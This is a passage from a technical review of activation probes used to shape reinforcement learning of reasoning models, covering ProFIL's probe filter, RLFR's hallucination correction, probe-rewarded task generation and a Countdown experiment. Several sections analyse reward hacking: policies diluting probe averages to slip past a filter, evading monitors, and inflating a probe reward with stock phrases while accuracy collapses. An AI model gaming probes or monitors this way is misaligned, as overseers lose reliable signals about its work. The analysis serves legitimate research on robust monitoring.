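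The early gap probably arises in part because the monitor is instructed to return "N/A" rather than guess too early, whereas the probe and the forced answer always favour one option. The gap might have been smaller if the monitor had been allowed to guess from slight hints in the text.

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA without change, so poor transfer could explain the low early accuracy on GPQA. This is unlikely for DeepSeek-R1, because forced answering, which uses no trained probe, gives nearly the same result. Over the whole chain, the probes predicted 67.77 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA and 50.74 per cent of GPT-OSS's, and further training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference.

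On MMLU, attention probes predicted the final answer less accurately for smaller models, with average accuracy falling from 87.98 per cent for the full DeepSeek-R1 to 73.41 per cent for its 32-billion-parameter distilled version, 64.46 per cent for the 7-billion version and 55.38 per cent for the 1.5-billion version. The smaller models also showed a narrower gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models need more written reasoning to reach an answer. ProFIL's experiments use models at the small end of this range, so DeepSeek-R1's results may overstate how early the models in those experiments settle on an answer.

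The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were well calibrated, so Boppana and colleagues could use the probes' confidence to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. On MMLU, stopping at 95 per cent confidence preserved 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80 per cent confidence preserved the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. The probe for GPT-OSS was overconfident on GPQA, which shows that calibration can fail on a new set of questions.

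### How accurate ProFIL's probes are

ProFIL's probe has a different target from the ones above. It predicts whether a step comes after the commitment point, and it doesn't have to identify the answer. ProFIL uses a separate probe for each domain, and *Drop the Act* reports these figures:

| Domain | Base model | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 13 and 19 | 0.924 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama-8B | 13 and 19 | 0.928 |
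| ToolUse | Qwen-7B | 14 and 21 | 0.976 |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-7B | 14 and 21 | 0.991 |

It is unclear which data these figures come from. *Drop the Act* labels them "train-split" in the caption to its main results, which would mean they come from the examples used to fit the probes. But its appendix gives the same four numbers as held-out figures from the best training epoch. Figures from the training data would be weak evidence of how the probes perform on new text. Held-out figures would probably be a little too high if the same held-out data was used to choose the best epoch.

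The appendix also leaves unclear whether the data was split by problem or by step. If steps from one chain appear on both sides of the split, the probe can score well by recognising the problem. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoided this by keeping every version of a question on the same side of the split. Either way, ProFIL's four figures are for text that the base model wrote on the kinds of problem the probe was trained on.

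A high AUROC might also come from a step's position. Every step after a chain's commitment point has label 1, so late steps are more likely to be positive than early ones. In an invented example with four chains of ten steps and commitment points at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, a classifier that used only the step's number as its score would reach an AUROC of 0.90. Real chains vary in length, which would probably lower the figure. But *Drop the Act* reports no position-only baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.924 on GSM8K reflects commitment rather than a rough measure of how far the reasoning has gone.

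### Prediction and cause

A probe can predict a label without detecting its cause, because training favors any pattern in the activations that correlates with the label. The AUROC can be the same whether or not the probe detects the cause.

A probe can decode information that does not determine the model's answer. In the hint experiments, Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from Qwen's and Gemma's activations at the end of the reasoning with more than 86 per cent accuracy, even when the model's answer did not follow the hint. They leave open which features their other probes use to detect hint-driven reasoning and whether those features help cause it, and they did not alter the activations to find out.

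Cox and colleagues ran such a test, known as steering. While the model wrote its reasoning and answer, they added a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations at one layer, pushing a model that had correctly answered "no" towards "yes", or the reverse. For comparison, they added vectors of the same length in random directions at right angles to w. A large enough push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing between two options would change its answer about half the time. At high strengths, the random vectors approached that rate. Steering along the probe's direction was more effective in every combination of model and task, with the largest difference in the bigger models.

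The steered reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi wrote after steering that he is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

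This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model had fixed its answer before reasoning, because Cox and colleagues also applied the push while the model was writing the answer, so some of the changes may come from a direct effect on those last tokens. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer to separate the two effects.

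Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. For anachronisms, the probe still had an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began, but steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did. They speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they write than on an answer represented beforehand. The probe's direction may still have a causal role, since steering at a different layer or with a different method might have worked, but the result shows that a high AUROC is no substitute for testing the direction by intervention. This experiment is also closer to ProFIL's setting than the successful ones, because ProFIL's models are reasoning models too.

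The same steering test does not carry over directly to ProFIL's probe, because the probe has eight heads with shifting token weights and therefore no single direction to add. A simpler check would compare steps at the same position in chains of the same length, some before the commitment point and some after it. If the probe still separated the two groups, position could not explain the result, though a difference in wording still could.

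## Withholding reward from rollouts with a high probe score

The probe gives every reasoning step a score between 0 and 1, but GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout. ProFIL therefore uses a rule called the probe filter, which averages a rollout's step scores and gives the rollout no reward and no advantage if the average reaches a threshold.

### The algorithm line by line

*Drop the Act* gives this procedure for each prompt:

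1. Sample K = 8 rollouts from the policy.
2. Run the verifier on each answer to get a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Run the text of each rollout through a frozen copy of the base model and record the activations at the probe's two layers.
4. Score each step with the probe and average the scores over the rollout. Call the average p̄.
5. If p̄ is at or above the training threshold τ, set the rollout's reward to zero.
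6. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting rewards over all eight rollouts, including the filtered ones.
7. Compute every rollout's advantage, then set the advantage of the filtered rollouts to zero.
8. Update the policy with these advantages, as in ordinary GRPO.

Write gₖ = 1 if rollout k has p̄ below τ, and gₖ = 0 otherwise. Then

r̃ₖ = gₖ · rₖ

Aₖ = gₖ · (r̃ₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

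The threshold τ is 0.5 in three of the task domains and 0.2 in programming.

The factor gₖ sets a filtered rollout's reward to zero in line 5, which changes μ and σ and therefore the advantage of every rollout in the group. It also sets the filtered rollout's advantage to zero in line 7, which affects only that rollout.

### Worked groups

The earlier group of eight has five correct rollouts and three wrong ones. Suppose τ is 0.5, two of the correct rollouts have average probe scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the other six rollouts score below 0.5. The filter sets the rewards of the two high-scoring rollouts to zero, so the mean reward falls from 0.625 to 0.375. The standard deviation stays at 0.484, because three ones and five zeros have the same spread as five ones and three zeros.

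| Rollouts | Advantage in plain GRPO | Advantage with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, low score | +0.775 | +1.291 |
| Two correct, high score | +0.775 | 0 |
| Three wrong, low score | −1.291 | −0.775 |

Without line 7, the two filtered rollouts would have had an advantage of −0.775, the same as a wrong answer. The filter also changes the update for the other six rollouts, reinforcing the correct ones two-thirds more and discouraging the wrong ones 40 per cent less.

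The effect grows with the number of filtered rollouts. If four of the five correct rollouts had high scores, the remaining one would get an advantage of +2.646 and each of the three wrong ones −0.378. The remaining correct rollout would get about 3.4 times the reinforcement it gets in plain GRPO, so anything unusual about it, good or bad, would have a large influence on the policy.

If all five correct rollouts had high probe scores, every reward in the group would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Plain GRPO would use the same group to train the policy to prefer the five correct rollouts to the three incorrect ones.

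A training guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a real run that stalled in a similar way. The run's training software excluded every rollout that reached the length limit. Many good rollouts were that long, so too few remained in each group to differ from one another, and the reward stopped improving. The reported loss gave no indication of the cause. In a ProFIL run, it would be useful to log the share of groups in which every correct rollout is filtered.

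The filter can also create a signal where plain GRPO has none. When all eight rollouts are correct, plain GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. If two of the eight have high probe scores, the mean reward becomes 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the six kept rollouts each get an advantage of +0.577 and the other two get 0. The policy can therefore learn to avoid padding on problems it always solves, where it least needs further reasoning.

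### Ignoring a rollout is not punishing it

A filtered rollout has an advantage of zero, so the update does not directly make it more or less likely. It can still become less likely indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. Suppose a kept rollout and a filtered one share the same derivation, but then the kept one gives its answer and the filtered one starts a new heading. Reinforcing the kept rollout makes answering at that point more likely and starting a new heading less likely. Real rollouts rarely have identical text, so in practice this effect depends on the policy generalising from one derivation to another.

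Punishing the filtered rollout would also have discouraged the derivation it contains. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for language models, raises this objection to punishing outputs that run past a length limit. The reasoning in such an output may be sound, and a penalty for length alone can confuse the model about whether that reasoning was good. *DAPO* therefore tries leaving these outputs out of the update. The same argument supports line 7 of ProFIL's algorithm, since a correct rollout with a padded ending is mostly worth imitating until the padding starts.

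Line 7 has a drawback: it also applies to wrong rollouts. Suppose one of the three wrong rollouts in the worked group has an average score above 0.5. Its reward was already zero, so μ and σ do not change, but its advantage goes from −0.775 to 0 while the other two stay at −0.775. On a problem that the policy often gets wrong, the update therefore discourages short wrong answers but not padded ones.

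Wrong rollouts should rarely be filtered if the probe works as intended, because its training labels mark every step as 0 in a chain that never reaches a correct forced answer. But a simulation in *Drop the Act* suggests that this is common in programming. At a checkpoint with 11 per cent accuracy, a threshold of 0.5 would have filtered 59 per cent of the rollouts. Even if these included every correct rollout, at least 81 per cent of them would be wrong. The threshold of 0.2 used for programming would filter at least as many rollouts. The paper does not report whether this filtering makes wrong answers longer or more padded, so the harm is only inferred.

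With the filter, a group's advantages no longer sum to zero. In the first worked group they sum to 3 × 1.291 − 3 × 0.775 = +1.549. If all eight rollouts opened with the same phrase, plain GRPO would leave that phrase's probability roughly unchanged, because the positive and negative advantages would cancel. The filtered update would reinforce the phrase, although it has nothing to do with correctness or padding. Such effects should mostly average out over many groups, since the policy will sample other phrases in other groups, but they make individual updates noisier.

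*Drop the Act* says that filtered rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient, which determines how the weights change. But the standard GRPO formula, as given in *Navigate the Unknown* (2025), includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, and this penalty is separate from the advantage. If a training run uses this penalty, a rollout with zero advantage still pulls the policy towards the reference model, unless the software also removes the penalty for that rollout. *Drop the Act* does not specify whether its runs used such a penalty, so its claim may not be strictly true.

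### One average for the whole rollout

The probe scores each step, but the filter uses only the average score. For example, two correct rollouts might each have ten steps, with steps before the commitment point scoring 0.05 and later steps scoring 0.95. If the first rollout has four later steps, its average is (6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.41, and the filter keeps it. If the second has six, its average is 0.59, and the filter removes it.

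In the first worked group, the kept rollout would get +1.291 on every token, including those in its four surplus steps. Plain GRPO would have given each of those tokens only +0.775, so the filter reinforces padding that stays below the threshold more strongly than plain GRPO does. The removed rollout loses the credit for all of its steps, including the four that solved the problem.

ProFIL changes which rollouts receive credit, but it still spreads credit evenly within each rollout it keeps, as plain GRPO does. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this even spread as one way GRPO can reinforce overthinking, and reports that successful rollouts contain more checking after the answer.

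Because the filter uses an average, the policy could also pass it without removing any padding. If the second rollout had three more early steps at 0.05, its average would fall to (7 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.95) / 13 = 0.47, below the threshold. Splitting the early derivation into shorter paragraphs could have the same effect, because each paragraph counts as one step regardless of its length. *Drop the Act* reports no test for either form of dilution. A simple check would be to compare the number of early steps before and after training.

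### Close variants of the filter

Several similar rules would also discourage padded rollouts. The table applies them to the first worked group, where two correct rollouts have high scores.

| Rule | Three correct, low score | Two correct, high score | Three wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | +0.775 | +0.775 | −1.291 |
| ProFIL | +1.291 | 0 | −0.775 |
| Zero reward, ordinary advantage | +1.291 | −0.775 | −0.775 |
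| Filtered rollouts dropped before computing μ and σ | +1.000 | 0 | −1.000 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for a high score | +1.155 | 0 | −1.155 |

ProFIL's rule is not equivalent to dropping the filtered rollouts, although one version of *Drop the Act* calls dropping them "an equivalent alternative". When all eight rollouts are correct and two have high probe scores, ProFIL gives each of the other six an advantage of +0.577. If the two are dropped instead, the remaining six all have a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about padding.

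*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form of this difference for a filter on outputs that reach a length limit. It uses PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a learned prediction of the average reward. If the prediction covers only the outputs that pass the filter, training raises the average reward among them but doesn't push the policy towards passing. If the prediction covers all outputs, training also pushes the policy towards passing, as long as passing outputs earn more than the average.

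The same algebra works for ProFIL if one leaves out the division by σ. Let q be the probability that a rollout passes the filter and m the share of passing rollouts that are correct. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The average update under the three rules is then

- zero reward, ordinary advantage: ∇(qm) = q∇m + m∇q
- ProFIL: ∇(qm) − qm∇q = q∇m + m(1 − q)∇q
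- filtered rollouts dropped: ∇(qm) − m∇q = q∇m

All three rules share the term q∇m, which pushes towards accuracy among passing rollouts, but they differ in how strongly they push the policy to pass the filter. In the worked group, six of eight rollouts pass and three of those six are correct, so q = 0.75 and m = 0.5. The strength of the push towards passing is then 0.5 with zero reward alone, 0.125 with ProFIL and 0 when filtered rollouts are dropped.

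ProFIL's push also weakens as more rollouts pass the filter, because 1 − q is the share that are filtered out. Once 95 per cent pass, the push is a twentieth as strong as it would be with zero reward alone. The weaker push may leave some padding in place, but it also puts less pressure on the policy to find text that the probe scores wrongly. Neither effect has been tested for ProFIL.

The problem with wrong rollouts reappears in another form in the term q∇m. The share m rises when wrong answers become right, but also when wrong rollouts become padded enough to fail the filter.

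### Evidence from filters on length

*Drop the Act* does not compare these variants. The closest experiment is in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which applies the same three rules to outputs cut off at about 8,000 tokens. These outputs have no final answer, so they get a reward of zero. The experiment used 16 rollouts per prompt and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that ProFIL uses for tool use and multiple-choice questions.

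When the Skywork team dropped the cut-off outputs from the group statistics, accuracy rose among the outputs that finished, but the share that did not finish rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The team regard this as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its measured reward without doing what its designers want. When the cut-off outputs instead received ordinary negative advantages, the policy learned to finish more often and overall accuracy improved. The rule that corresponds to ProFIL's gave results between these two, as expected from the algebra. All three models had the same accuracy on a mathematics competition when later allowed 32,000 tokens. The team chose not to filter in their final training.

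Zhou, Mang and colleagues also found that dropping cut-off outputs entirely was harmful. When they did this with a nine-billion-parameter model on programming problems, the share of cut-off outputs approached 100 per cent. But training without any filter collapsed repeatedly. In the most stable of their three runs, they ignored cut-off outputs in the policy update but still counted their rewards in the prediction, which is the closest of the three methods to ProFIL's rule. They ran each method only once, so the ranking could partly reflect chance.

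Other results on length are also mixed. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that ignoring overlong outputs helped in an early training stage with a limit of 8,000 tokens, where negative rewards added a lot of noise. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000, penalizing them gave better results and more concise outputs. On the Countdown puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found that ignoring overlong outputs led to the longest responses of all the methods it compared, probably because these outputs were no longer penalized. A graded penalty gave the shortest responses but limited exploration and performance.

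These experiments support the prediction that dropping filtered rollouts from the statistics lets the unwanted behaviour grow, but they do not settle whether ignoring or punishing those rollouts works better. They also do not test the risk that a policy rewords its padding to lower the probe score, because rewording does not help an output stay within a length limit.

### Penalties for rollouts and for steps

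Subtracting a penalty from the reward affects wrong rollouts differently than ProFIL does. Suppose again that one of the three wrong rollouts in the worked group has a high score, and that the penalty is 0.5. That rollout's reward is −0.5 and its advantage is −1.780, compared with −0.831 for the other two wrong rollouts. A padded wrong answer is therefore penalized more than an unpadded one, whereas under ProFIL it would not be penalized at all.

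The drawback of a penalty is additional pressure on the probe. If all eight rollouts are wrong, ProFIL sets every advantage to zero, but a penalty still favours the rollouts with low scores. The policy can gain by lowering its probe score on problems it cannot solve. An ICML abstract, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reports a similar trade-off, in which monitors that leak more learning signal suppress reward hacking but are evaded more often.

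*Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) proposes a gentler rule that needs no threshold. A wrong answer gets zero, and a correct answer's reward shrinks with the share of text that comes after the answer first appears. If the two padded rollouts in the worked group kept 60 per cent of their reward, their advantage would be +0.172, against +1.092 for the other correct rollouts and −1.206 for the wrong ones. A padded correct answer would still rank above a wrong one, and a small change in padding could not cut a rollout's reward from full to zero.

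None of these rules separates the useful steps of a rollout from the surplus ones. A per-step penalty would do so by subtracting each step's probe score from the advantage of its tokens. In a correct rollout with an advantage of +0.775, a step that scores 0.05 would get +0.725 and a step that scores 0.95 would get −0.175. The policy would learn to keep the derivation and drop the repetition, even if every rollout in the group contained both.

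*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar rule that does not use ProFIL's probe. The rule gives important tokens in a correct rollout a bonus and penalizes redundant ones once the rollout exceeds a length budget. Wrong rollouts keep their ordinary advantage, so they gain nothing from padding. *Know When to Stop* (2026) also assigns credit to separate segments of a rollout. It argues that token counts are a poor guide to overthinking, because a length penalty falls equally on legitimate complex reasoning.

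Per-step penalties depend more than the filter does on the accuracy of each score. In the earlier example, where a bug is fixed after the code has passed six of ten tests, the repair is labeled as surplus, so the probe may score it at 0.95. If the other nine steps score 0.05, the rollout's average is only 0.14 and the filter keeps the whole rollout, including the repair. A per-step penalty would directly discourage the repair. The average is a crude measure of padding, but it protects isolated useful steps from label and probe errors.

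## Using the probe score itself as the reward

ProFIL's probe can only cancel a verifier's reward entirely or leave it unchanged. Many tasks have no verifier that is easy to run, and for these the probe score can serve as the reward. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the probe scores highly. Three studies from 2026 tried this, one on false factual claims, one on writing training tasks and one on an arithmetic puzzle. The policy improved at the intended task in the first two, but in the third its probe score rose to almost 1 while its accuracy collapsed.

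### RLFR: rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues applied RLFR to false claims (hallucinations) in the long answers of Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking claims by web search is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training, so they did it once to label a large dataset, then trained probes to predict the labels.

Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted about five million checkable claims, or 65 per answer, and looked each one up twice. If the two verdicts disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Gemini labelled 65.5 per cent of the claims as supported and 22.9 per cent as unsupported.

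Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract (withdraw without replacing) each unsupported claim. It maintained 39 per cent of the claims, tried to correct 48 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. By Gemini's grading, only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, but 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

These labels trained four probes. One locates claims in the text, one estimates whether a claim is false, one grades corrections and one grades retractions. The probe for false claims has an AUROC of 0.94, and the two grading probes have 0.88 each. A training step then runs as follows:

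1. The policy answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer, and the probes pick out claims that are probably false.
3. In a separate context, the policy writes 32 alternative responses to each flagged claim.
4. The original Gemma, acting as a judge, checks that each response is legible, specific and consistent with its declared action.
5. The grading probe for that action scores the responses that pass.
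6. The update compares the 32 rewards and reinforces the better responses.

Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the product of legibility, relevance and the probe score. The exact rule in their appendix is more complicated:

- An illegible or badly formatted response gets −0.2.
- A response gets 0 if it is vague, mentions the correction exercise, or does something other than its declared action.
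- A correction gets its probe score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. The upper limit drops to 0.65 if a stricter judge finds the replacement too unspecific.
- A retraction gets 0.65 × (probe score − λ), with the part in brackets limited to the same range.

λ controls the mix of retractions and corrections. Retracting is easier than correcting, so without it the policy might retract everything. The target is 40 per cent retractions and 60 per cent corrections. After each round, λ changes by 0.2 times the difference between the actual share of retractions and 0.4, so a round with 70 per cent retractions raises it by 0.06. If λ has reached 0.2, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.65 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.455, which is less than a correction with a score of 0.5 earns.

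The results during training suggest that this constraint was necessary. The original model correctly retracted about 13 per cent of the false claims that the probes caught and fixed 4 per cent. After 60 steps, the policy retracted 50 per cent and fixed fewer than 3 per cent. By step 96, it retracted 21 per cent and fixed 10 per cent, a shift that a rising λ should cause. When training ended at step 360, it retracted 36 per cent and fixed 17 per cent.

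The rule also trained Gemma to stop maintaining true claims that the probes flag by mistake. Maintaining a claim earns nothing, while any correction that passes the checks earns at least 0.1, even if the original claim was true. Gemma maintained between 29 and 44 per cent of these mistakenly flagged claims before training and none in the final system, though there is only about one such claim per answer.

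### What the 58 per cent consists of

The main result is a 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. It applies to the policy together with the probes, which scan each answer as the policy writes it. When they flag a claim, the policy writes 32 responses, the system inserts the best one into the answer, and the policy continues from there. The detailed results allow a count of false claims per answer at each stage:

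| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, without the probes | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Using the trained model without the probes therefore gives only the 10-point improvement. The reward applied to responses to flagged claims, so this improvement in ordinary writing is a by-product. The trained policy makes about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the improvement does not come from making fewer claims.

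The 35 points come from the effect of a correction on the text after it. A policy that has just withdrawn an invented date is less likely to build on that date, and may make fewer false claims in general. Much of this effect occurs without reinforcement learning. When the untrained Gemma used the same probes and inserted its own corrections, false claims fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. With direct fixes included, the untrained system reduced false claims by about 31 per cent, so roughly half of the 58 per cent reduction does not require training the policy.

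The last 13 points are a net figure. The probes catch 5.4 of the remaining 9.6 false claims, and the policy fixes or properly retracts 3.1 of those. It also wrongly retracts 0.9 true claims, so the net gain is 2.2 claims.

Inserted corrections also derailed the answer in about 3 per cent of cases. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy retracted its claim that the case existed, then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

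Gemini supplied the training labels and also judged the final results. If it marks a false claim as supported in both training and evaluation, a policy that learned to exploit such errors would appear to improve. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but report no error rate. Some of Gemini's grades are also lenient. For example, it counted an invented citation as fixed when the policy replaced it with a general remark that numerous studies support the point. The reduction is large enough that grading errors are unlikely to explain all of it, but a different judge might have produced a different figure.

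### Cost and side effects

Using Gemini with web search to compute the rewards for the first 300 steps would have cost $344,064, at 32,768 responses per step and $35 per thousand searches. Computing the probe rewards for the same steps took 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much. In a summary for Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure for the probe rewards, about $2,500 for the whole run of 360 steps, and do not explain the difference.

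Neither figure includes the cost of the labels. Checking five million claims twice in batches of ten, and grading about 660,000 corrections and retractions, would take about 1.65 million requests, or about $58,000 at the same price per request. On this rough estimate, the probes are five to six times cheaper for a single run, and the 90-fold saving applies only to further runs that reuse the same probes.

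A simpler alternative would be to ask Gemma to grade its own responses from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues tested this without any training by sampling 256 responses to each flagged claim and choosing among them. Choosing by probe score resolved 34 per cent of the false claims, while choosing by Gemma's grades resolved 22 per cent. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such grades hallucinated more than before. The comparison supports RLFR's premise that activations can contain a judgement the model does not express well in words.

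General ability barely changed. The trained policy scored within one point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks, including GSM8K (73.0, against 72.3 for the original) and GPQA (27.3, against 26.3). On the tenth, MMLU, the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in this test set-up, while Google reports 83.8.

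### Training a model to write useful problems

GRPO needs problems that the policy solves some of the time. One way to get such problems is to train a second model, a task generator, to write them. But measuring the difficulty of a new problem requires a solver to attempt it several times, and a single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced those attempts with a probe. They collected its training labels once, by running the solver eight times on each of a set of generated tasks. They labelled a task 1 if one, two or three of the attempts succeeded. For software tasks, they ran the solver only three times and labelled a task 1 if some attempts succeeded and some failed. The probe predicts this label from the activations of a frozen copy of the generator as it processes the task.

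An automatic check first determines whether a task is valid. A code puzzle has to run, and a software bug has to make a previously passing test fail. An invalid task gets a reward of −0.2 in every run. A valid task gets the probe's logit, which is its score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. Logits preserve differences that the sigmoid would compress. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but their logits, 2.9 and 4.6, differ by 1.7.

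The table gives the share of tasks in the target range of difficulty, measured with real attempts by the solver, and the share that belong to the most common topic. (For software, the last column is the share of bugs in the most frequently edited file.)

| Tasks | Solver size | In target range, before and after | Most common topic, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code puzzles | 3 billion | 10.1% → 20.0% | 32% → 74% |
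| Code puzzles | 7 billion | 5.3% → 12.6% | 29% → 67% |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | 24.7% → 41.9% | 61% → 75% |
| Mathematics | 7 billion | 16.6% → 27.9% | 61% → 52% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar software | 27 billion | 9.8% → 19.6% | 61% → 72% |

The mathematics figures cover only problems whose answers two stronger models agreed on. The software result comes from one training run and small counts (6 of 61 bugs before training and 29 of 148 after). The share of bugs the solver always fixed fell from 72 to 20 per cent, but the share it never fixed rose from 18 to 61 per cent. The generator had mostly learned to write harder bugs, many of them harder than intended.

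For the 3-billion-parameter solver, rewarding the generator with the probe score even worked better than using the solver's actual results. Training on the actual results took 53,700 attempts and reached 14.0 per cent, while the probe needed 22,600 attempts for its labels and reached 20.0 per cent. This is probably because the actual results are a sparse signal. If one task in ten is in the target range, about two-thirds of groups of four contain no such task (0.9⁴ = 0.66), and the solver's results don't distinguish between the valid tasks in those groups. The probe ranks every valid task, including those that miss the target.

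### What the reward variants changed

Wolf and colleagues compared their reward, which combines the validity check with the probe's raw logit, with two variants. One dropped the check and used the probe's probability alone. The other kept the check but clipped the probability to between 0.1 and 0.95, as RLFR does. The original reward gave the best combination of useful and varied tasks. Clipping gives all tasks above 0.95 the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from the differences between them.

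They also varied the penalty for moving away from the original model. A weaker penalty produced more tasks in the target range but less variety, and the mathematics run collapsed at a weight of 0.02. They chose weights of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.05 for code.

Even at those settings, almost three-quarters of the code puzzles for the smaller solver were about sorting. One puzzle sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last total, which is the sum of the list. The solver succeeded in two of eight attempts, so the puzzle counts as useful. Wolf and colleagues report how often solvers succeed on such tasks, but not whether a solver trained on them improves.

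Two remedies restored some variety. Rewarding each puzzle with the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share about sorting only slightly, from 74 to 69 per cent, and the share in the target range fell from 20.0 to 17.3 per cent. The other remedy trains a new probe to reject puzzles that the original probe wrongly scored as useful. In a single run that used the lower of these two probes' scores as the reward, the share of puzzles on the most common topic fell to 32 per cent, the same as before training, and 15.3 per cent of puzzles were in the target range. When the new probe's score alone was the reward, the generator wrote almost nothing but very easy text-manipulation puzzles.

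### Why an accurate probe may teach nothing

A probe can classify a varied test set well and still be useless as a reward. Suppose it separates trivial tasks from difficult ones, but the current policy writes only difficult ones. If the probe gives all of those tasks the same score, every advantage is zero.

Wolf and colleagues therefore measure how much the reward varies across 512 tasks from the original generator, and avoid probes with very low variance. They tested this with a short training run for each of 12 probes. Reward increased more for probes with higher variance (a correlation of 0.74), but mainly because the code probes had both higher variance and larger gains than the mathematics probes. Among the six code probes alone, the correlation was −0.20. They conclude that the measure is only a coarse check.

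Even that may be too favourable, because some of the correlation may reflect the scale of the scores. Doubling all of a probe's logits quadruples their variance and doubles any gain in reward without making the tasks any better.

Standard GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 therefore produce almost exactly the same advantages as scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. When scores are nearly equal, the update may be just as large even though the differences could be noise. The probe needs to be able to rank the policy's current outputs, and neither its accuracy on old data nor the variance of its scores measures that directly.

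### Countdown: a near-perfect probe that failed

In Countdown, the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each exactly once. For example, it can make 62 from 97, 11 and 46 as 97 − 46 + 11. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained their small Qwen model with an ordinary verifier, then fitted the linear probe to the activations at the token that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98.

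Next they used the probe's probability as the whole reward for 100 steps. They still ran the verifier, but only to compare it with the probe. They did this once starting from the model that had already learned the puzzle with the verifier, and once starting from the model before any reinforcement learning.

| Starting point | Probe score during training | Verifier score during training | Held-out accuracy of the first answer |
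|---|---|---|---|
| After training with the verifier | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The report's headline losses of 25 and 22 points come from different measures. The 25-point loss is the drop in verifier score during the first run, while the 22-point loss is the drop in held-out accuracy in the other run. Held-out accuracy in the first run fell by 31 points.

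In the run that started from the stronger model, nothing looked wrong for about 30 steps. At step 20, the probe score was 0.56 and the verifier score was 0.58, slightly above its starting value. By step 60, the probe score had risen to 0.95 and the verifier score had fallen to 0.39. Someone who had stopped at step 20 could have reported that the probe was a safe reward. In the run that started from the weaker model, the two scores diverged from the beginning.

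Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the failure to style. They counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrase each rollout contained, such as "let me", "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. After ordinary training, correct solutions tended to contain more of them (a correlation of 0.32), and the probe had apparently learned this association among others. After training on the probe from the weaker model, every rollout contained at least three kinds, compared with 15 per cent of rollouts after ordinary training, and the correlation with correctness had dropped to 0.03. On the puzzle above, that policy generated a phrase announcing a step-by-step analysis and then the answer (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

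They also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's answers. Before this training, adding the direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. Afterwards, at one of the three strengths tested, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on style, because the test used only about 100 partial solutions and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

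### Safer ways to use the same probe

The probe was useful as long as it did not affect training. When the model wrote 16 solutions to each puzzle and the probe chose one, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested two ways of giving the probe a limited role in training and proposed a third.

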